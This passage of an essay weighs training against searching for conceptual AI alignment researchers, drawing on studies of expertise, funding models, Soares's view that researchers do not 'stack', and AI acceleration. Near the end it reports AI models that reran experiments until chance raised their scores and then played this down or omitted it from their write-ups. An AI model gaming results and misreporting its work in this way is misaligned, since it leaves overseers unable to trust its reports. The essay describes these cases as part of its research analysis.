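Other researchers have found differences between people that seem to change little over a career. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, analysed the publications of 2,887 physicists, along with data on scientists in other fields. Scientists tend to publish most when they are young, but once the researchers allowed for that, a physicist's most influential paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. The researchers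 then built a model in which a paper's impact is the product of two things:

impact of a paper = Q × luck

Luck varies from paper to paper within the same range for everyone, while each scientist has a constant Q. Given equal luck, a paper by a physicist with a Q of 4 would have twice the impact of a paper by one with a Q of 2.

If this is right, a physicist's tenth or fiftieth paper is on average no more influential than the first. This counts against Nanda's view that researchers keep improving their taste as they collect examples, at least if good taste leads to citations. But a constant Q can still reflect what a person learned before their first paper, at school, at university or from a supervisor. Q may also reflect a scientist's reputation, employer and collaborators rather than their ability, since these affect citations and tend to last too. Nobody can estimate Q well for people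 who gave up after a paper or two, so the model provides little evidence about whether they would have improved.

Some of these differences are visible at school. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Those who excelled in it were especially capable of advancing mathematics later, even though contest problems are quite unlike research. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes Goro Shimura, who thought that young people who are serious about mathematics lose nothing by ignoring the olympiad, and describes a lecture in which Andrew Wiles made a similar point. Evidently a test doesn't have to resemble research to pick out future researchers. Agarwal and Gaule say in their appendix that they cannot directly test whether a high score itself helps, by raising a student's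 confidence or making it easier to get into a better university.

They also found evidence that fixed talent doesn't fully explain research output. Participants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than people from rich countries who had been equally talented as teenagers, which works out to about a third fewer citations per paper. So even among people with the same measured talent, circumstances affected both how much they published and how influential each paper was. Some of the shortfall could reflect people who chose better-paid work, but an organisation looking for conceptual researchers would also miss those people.

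Practice and talent are the usual competing explanations of expertise. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 157 estimates from studies of more than 11,000 people. Deliberate practice, meaning structured activity done specifically to improve, explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Across all five areas it explained about 12%, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014).

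The figure for games is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.51. On average, a player who had practised one standard deviation more than the mean was about half a standard deviation better. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves much of the variation in skill unexplained. Among chess players who had reached master level, total practice ranged from slightly more than 3,000 hours to more than 23,000.

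These percentages measure how much of the difference between people is explained by practice, not how much people improve with it. If 100 violinists had all practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could have played a concerto without it. The percentages could also overstate the effect of practice, because people who are good at something tend to enjoy it and do more of it.

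Anders Ericsson, the psychologist most closely associated with deliberate practice, thought the figures were too low. Ericsson (2016) criticised a later analysis of sports by the same group for including 9 estimates, out of 52, that did not purely measure practice. He also criticised it for leaving out two studies in which coach-led individual training had correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 with whether athletes competed internationally or only nationally. His objection to loose definitions seems fair, since half an hour with a good coach is very different from half an hour of casual play. But the correlations he wanted to include are probably too high. They compare athletes from two separate levels and leave out everyone in between, and the statistics behind the first imply a sample of only about 30 people.

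Errors in people's memories of how much they practised also lower the estimates. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, accepts this and cites a reanalysis of chess and music that allowed for such errors and found that practice explained about a third of the differences in performance. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether Ericsson's theory can be tested. Except for the two figures that Ericsson singled out, all these estimates leave most of the differences between people unexplained by practice. Talent could account for the rest, but so could good teaching, an early start or errors in measuring performance.

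### What weaker feedback changes

Forecasters learn within months whether they were right, and mathematicians can check a proof. Conceptual alignment researchers often can't do either, so research on training and selection in those fields may not apply to them.

One argument is that we should expect less from training where feedback is weak. Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are all good at judging probabilities, and all get clear, repeated feedback. Political experts historically did not, and earlier research found that people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed to be experts in it. Deliberate practice also explains far more of the variation in performance in games than in professions, which fits the argument, although practice is harder to define and measure in professions.

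Teachers also need feedback to know what to teach. Psychologists had decades of evidence that people neglect how often similar events happen, so they could teach forecasters in 45 minutes to start from that frequency. Nobody has comparable evidence about which habits produce good conceptual research, so some habits that teachers pass on because they seem useful may be useless or harmful. This suggests that if training and selection both matter in forecasting, selection should matter more relative to training in conceptual research.

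The trouble is that selection needs feedback as well. The Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters after scoring people for a year, and Horowitz and colleagues count only forecasters who had answered at least 45 questions. Suppose that a single piece of work, once somebody has judged it, has a correlation of 0.3 with the person's real ability, and that the errors in judging different pieces are independent. The correlation after n pieces is then

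√(0.09n / (1 + 0.09(n − 1)))

The correlation is 0.90 with 45 pieces and 0.41 with two, which is about as accurate as the application scores at MATS. Choosing the top 2% would give a group 2.2 standard deviations above average with 45 pieces and about 1.0 with two. A program that can judge only two arguments from each applicant would therefore still find people well above average, but it would lose more than half the benefit of selecting. The loss could be larger in practice, because judges who share a mistaken view of alignment will make the same error about every piece, and reading more pieces won't correct it.

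Weak feedback might make training more valuable. Weather forecasters improve without a teacher because they see whether their forecasts were right. Beginners in conceptual research get few such corrections from the work itself, so a mentor or a good opponent in the builder-breaker game may help them more than a teacher would help a forecaster. The second year of the forecasting experiment offers weak evidence for this. People who had neither training nor a team did much worse than everyone else, as if training and teamwork could each partly make up for the lack of the other. But Satopää and colleagues found that training improved accuracy by about 10% for people working alone and about 11% for people working in teams.

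Even a well-tested short course produced only a modest gain in forecasting, so we should probably expect less from one in a field with weak feedback. Weak feedback would favour finding people over training them only if it harmed training more than selection, and none of these studies measured both in a field where feedback is poor.

The answer probably also differs between parts of the skill. The forecasting results, including the large gains from working in teams, should carry over fairly well to finding flaws in proposals, because learners can often check within a day whether an objection works. They should carry over much less well to choosing problems. The closest evidence on that is Waldinger's, from students who spent years near mathematicians whose excellence was clear to everyone because other mathematicians could check their proofs.

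## What does each answer imply for increasing the number of theorists?

Funders have to decide how to spend money on theorists before anyone settles whether training or searching works better. A funder who wants more people working on conceptual and theoretical alignment research should pay for teaching if people can learn the skill, and for searching if only a few people already have it. Some people think neither will achieve much, and that more theorists would hardly bring a solution closer.

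### If people can learn it

If people learn conceptual research by working closely with someone who is good at it, the number of theorists can grow only as fast as existing experts can take on students. Suppose 20 people can teach it, about as many as the mentors at AFFINE, and each supervises three students at a time. Suppose also that students need four years to become independent and that a quarter of them turn out to be strong.

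strong researchers per year = 20 mentors × 3 students × 0.25 ÷ 4 years = 3.75

Doubling the stipends would not produce more theorists here, because the mentors have no free places. If each mentor took twice as many students, the program could produce up to twice as many theorists, but each student would get half as much attention, and if that halved their chance of success, the number of theorists would stay the same.

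If every strong graduate also becomes a mentor, the number of mentors grows from 20 to 35 after four years, 61 after eight and 107 after twelve, or about 15% a year. That is respectable for a profession but slow if powerful AI is a few years away.

Mentoring also takes time from the mentor's own research. If each student takes a tenth of a mentor's working time for four years, and one in four succeeds, the mentor spends 1.6 years for each strong researcher trained. This is worthwhile if the new researcher then works for ten years, but less so if only two or three years remain in which the work can matter.

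A funder can improve these figures by helping mentors see early who won't succeed. Suppose that the three in four students who don't succeed leave after one year instead of four. Each strong researcher would then take 0.7 years of a mentor's time instead of 1.6, and the 20 mentors would produce 8.6 strong researchers a year instead of 3.75, because places would come free sooner. So being able to recognise the skill helps a great deal even if it is entirely teachable. But mentors who give up on people too quickly would lose those who develop slowly.

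If the skill is slow to form but people can learn it without a mentor, money limits how many theorists can be trained. Supporting one person for four years on Refine's stipend of about $3,000 a month costs about $144,000. If one in four people succeeds, each strong researcher costs about $576,000.

### If a few people have it and others can recognise them

A search has to give many people a chance, because most of them will not have the ability. Suppose 1,000 people want to try conceptual research and ten would be strong at it. The funder scores their applications, and the scores correlate with ability at 0.4, as some MATS scores seem to. The highest scorers get a year's trial at Refine's rate of pay.

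| People who get a trial | Strong people among them | Total stipends | Cost of each additional strong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | $3.6 million | $0.9 million |
| 300 | 7 | $10.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | $36 million | $8.4 million |

The people the scores miss become increasingly expensive to find. A funder willing to pay a proven genius $5 million, the sum Yudkowsky used as an example, should be glad to run 300 trials but should probably stop well before 1,000.

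These figures assume that a year is long enough to show who is strong. If it takes four years, as Benson-Tilsen thinks it might, even the smallest search could cost $14.4 million in stipends to find four strong people. Trial length affects the cost more than anything else in the table, and nobody knows how long a trial needs to be, so it would be worth running a few long ones to find out.

The funder could also pay more attention to where applicants come from. Agarwal and Gaule found that olympiad contestants from low-income countries published much less than equally talented contestants from rich countries. Many of them presumably never had the chance to do research, so an extra hundred applicants from such places may include more undiscovered talent than an extra hundred from Berkeley or London.

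Prizes for finished work, which Yudkowsky prefers to salaries, shift the risk from the funder to the researcher. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning would need a prize of $360,000 to make up, on average, for a year without Refine's stipend, and only people with savings could afford to try. The ELK contest avoided the problem by asking a question that a capable person could attempt in less than a week. For problems that take years, a funder would have to support people while they work, and could add prizes for those whose work turned out well.

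### Do strong researchers stack?

Nate Soares, who led MIRI for much of the time it was recruiting through workshops, doubts that more strong researchers would bring a solution much sooner. He says they do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, every skilled newcomer with real vision goes off in a new direction. He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's research and Christiano's, and thinks Wentworth's work does not really speed up either of them.

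Soares thinks this is healthy and that new fields often begin this way. There are very many possible approaches to alignment, and few people have an intuition strong enough to lead them towards a solution, so two such people will rarely start with similar approaches. He has tried several ways of getting people who can lead research to work in the same direction, and none worked, although he allows that somebody else might succeed.

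He illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every visionary's approach would work, but only after 30 years. However many visionaries join, the first solution arrives 30 years after the first of them started. He acknowledges that approaches really differ in length, so suppose instead that each one needs 20 years of work, which nobody can hurry, and then a stroke of luck that could come at any time and takes ten years on average. With n people on separate approaches, the first stroke of luck comes n times as soon:

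average time to first success = 20 + 10/n years

The work would take 30 years with one researcher, 22.5 with four and 20.6 with sixteen. If all of it could be divided evenly among the sixteen, they would finish in under two years.

One commenter replied that if the whole 30 years were a matter of luck, with no minimum, the average time for one of n researchers to succeed would be 30/n years. Sixteen people working separately would then do as well as a perfectly coordinated team. So the argument depends less on whether researchers can collaborate than on the 20-year minimum that nobody can shorten, and on whether the world has that long. The table shows the chance that somebody has succeeded by each of three deadlines.

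| Researchers | Average time to first success | Chance by year 19 | Chance by year 21 | Chance by year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| 4 | 22.5 years | 0% | 33% | 86% |
| 16 | 20.6 years | 0% | 80% | nearly 100% |

Recruiting does not help if the deadline is year 19, but if it is year 21, fifteen more people raise the chance of success from 10% to 80%. They bring the average date of success forward by less than ten years, so a funder who looked only at that average would undervalue them.

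The model also assumes that every approach works eventually, which several commenters thought was its main mistake. If only one approach in ten would ever work, and nobody can tell which without trying, the chance that at least one works is 10% with one researcher, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen. Adding researchers can then make the difference between having a solution and never having one, even if they do not speed one another up. Soares would probably accept this, since he hopes that at least one visionary is on to something.

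He also thinks that assistants and like-minded colleagues could make one visionary about twice as fast. In his model, that would cut 30 years to 15, which saves more time than having sixteen separate approaches. If he is right, a funder should first hire people to help those who already have a promising approach. Programs like MATS are already good at producing such helpers. Students' tendency to absorb a mentor's assumptions would even be an advantage here.

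The best sign that theorists can speed each other up a little is the FairBot theorem, which Yudkowsky and Christiano both helped to prove. Thornley also built on earlier theorists' problems, as did Friedl and colleagues, but only years later. That is different from speeding those theorists up, and it fits Soares's view that the work has to happen in sequence.

Another commenter argued that researchers help later ones by mapping the problem. A newcomer today can read why a dozen obvious ideas fail instead of spending a year on each. If so, the 20 years would be shorter for people who start later, and recruiting more researchers now would help the next generation even if it did not help this one.

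### When the best researcher matters most

A different reply to Soares accepts that researchers work separately, but holds that progress depends on the best of them rather than the average. If talent varies enormously, adding people improves the chance of getting someone exceptional. The usual way to describe such variation is a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are many times better than the rest:

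share of people with at least x times the minimum ability = 1/xᵃ

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means more extreme talent. When a is 2, one person in four has at least twice the minimum ability and one in a hundred has at least ten times. The expected ability of the best of n people then grows roughly in proportion to

n^(1/a)

so with an a of 2, four times as many people means that the best of them is about twice as good. Among 16 people, the best has on average about 7 times the minimum ability, and among 64 people about 14 times. One commenter who simulated a heavy-tailed distribution found that the best grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which corresponds to an a close to 1.

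Ability may not be distributed like this. If it follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 400 is 3.0 above it, which is a much smaller gain for four times the money. Nobody has measured how ability in conceptual alignment research is distributed, and measuring it would be hard while experts disagree about which work is good.

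The reply also assumes that newcomers are as good, on average, as the people already in the field. If the most able people joined first, because they were the most likely to notice the problem unprompted, the newcomers would be less able and the best researchers would stay the same. A field that already has the best 16 of the 64 possible researchers gains nothing on this measure by hiring the other 48. The natural response is to search widely among people who have never heard of alignment, because they had no chance to join early.

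Finally, ability has to shorten the work. If someone twice as good would need ten years where others need 20, talent can meet a deadline that adding people alone cannot. But Soares suspects that the ideas that lead to a solution may occur only to people who grew up with an earlier generation's partial successes and failures, as he thinks has often happened in mathematics and physics. Another commenter, who had watched several academic fields develop, estimated that a younger generation takes 20 to 30 years to seriously challenge the founders. If so, even a genius would have to wait for the earlier generation's failures. But Einstein did not wait for a generation of failed attempts at relativity, so the delay is evidently not universal.

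The disagreement is therefore about the minimum time. Soares's argument requires it to be long, and to stay long no matter how many researchers there are or how gifted they are. His critics' argument requires either that the minimum is short or that talented researchers can reduce it.

### Buying time and raising intelligence

People who expect a long minimum usually want to delay powerful AI. In the table of deadlines, moving the deadline from year 19 to year 25 raises a lone researcher's chance of success from zero to 39%, and that of sixteen researchers from zero to nearly 100%. On this model, delay makes each recruit much more valuable but does not replace recruiting, so people who want more theorists and people who want to slow AI down have a reason to support each other's goals.

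Yudkowsky and Soares want to go further and raise human intelligence. They explain why in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?* They do not think alignment is unsolvable, but they think people today are not smart enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Humanity survived that mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a second try with superintelligent AI. They hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting unworkable ideas to work.

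Using biotechnology to raise intelligence makes most sense if the ability is rare, can't be taught, and depends heavily on general intelligence. Suppose a strong theorist needs an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above average. In an ordinary group of 100,000 people, about three would qualify. If biotechnology raised everyone in the group by one standard deviation, about 135 would. Even a perfect search of the original group would find only the three.

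But the assumption about intelligence is doubtful. If the ability depends mostly on patience with confusion, or on years of relevant study, raising IQ would produce fewer theorists than this.

Benson-Tilsen (2025), who now works on human intelligence amplification, makes a broader case for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He thinks humanity is still short of ideas, both for aligning AI and for persuading everyone not to build it. Ideas matter especially for what he calls one-shot problems, where the first mistake is fatal and trial and error is impossible. He also notes that a good outcome usually takes more understanding than a bad one. For example, cutting into a patient is easy, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next.

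People have objected that many of the extra geniuses would go to work on making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some would, but argues that smarter researchers would see the danger more easily, and that a society which reliably puts its brightest people to harmful use has a problem that also needs more brainpower to solve. This seems too optimistic if AI development continues in the meantime. People who build AI can learn by trying things, as he says, so they would probably turn extra talent into results sooner than alignment theorists could.

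The supplement largely avoids that objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares propose raising intelligence only after governments have shut down frontier AI development. They write that even enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and would not win a six-year race. Methods that change genes before birth would take even longer, producing no adult researchers until the mid-2040s at the earliest. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure that the biotechnology will work, and accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab by whoever controlled it. So for anyone who doubts that a long halt is possible, human intelligence amplification offers little help with the shortage of theorists.

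### What fast-improving AI does to these sums

A student who begins four years of training in January 2027 will finish in 2031, and AI may have changed a great deal by then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, AI research will be fully automated in less than a year.

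Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that human theorists lose the ability to affect the outcome, either because AI has overtaken them or because something has gone badly wrong. The student then has a 41% chance of finishing in time, while someone who already has the ability and needs only three months to get up to speed has a 95% chance. To be equally useful for the same money, training would have to produce about 2.3 times as many strong researchers as searching. If the yearly chance is 5%, it would have to produce only 1.2 times as many, so a funder who expects slow AI progress should care much less about how long training takes.

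AI progress may be slower than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolations from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete at an 80% success rate gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap has been widening.

AI is also improving unevenly, which matters more for the kind of researcher a funder should want. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and scored every attempt on benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not help. Eight hours is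 not long for a person, but the agents need little guidance on problems like these. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with ones that are hard to supervise, such as ELK.

AI does much worse when somebody has to judge whether an idea is good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test for Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance improved their scores, then played this down or left it out when they wrote up their results. Newer models that seemed to know the paper still fell short, but Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

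In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering and produced two papers, which the human reviewers firmly rejected. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and when AI reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats and carried on in the same direction. This looks very much like what Wentworth says human researchers do when they flinch from a hard problem.

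Conceptual research gets little help from improvements of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's tests, staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to take over running alignment experiments, but groups designing the benchmarks with conceptual research. AI's lag in conceptual work makes people who can frame problems more valuable for now. This is why AFFINE teaches that skill, and it fits the rising demand for Connectors that employers forecast to MATS. But the lag may not last the four years that a student starting today is counting on.

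AI may also shorten the minimum time in Soares's model. Suppose that 12 of the 20 years consist of proofs, experiments and other work with checkable results, and that AI does this work ten times as fast. The 12 years become 1.2, but the eight spent choosing problems and judging arguments don't change, so the minimum falls to 9.2 years. Even much faster AI could not reduce it below eight years unless it could help with those tasks too. Any time that experienced theorists spend checking plausible but misleading AI work would increase the minimum.
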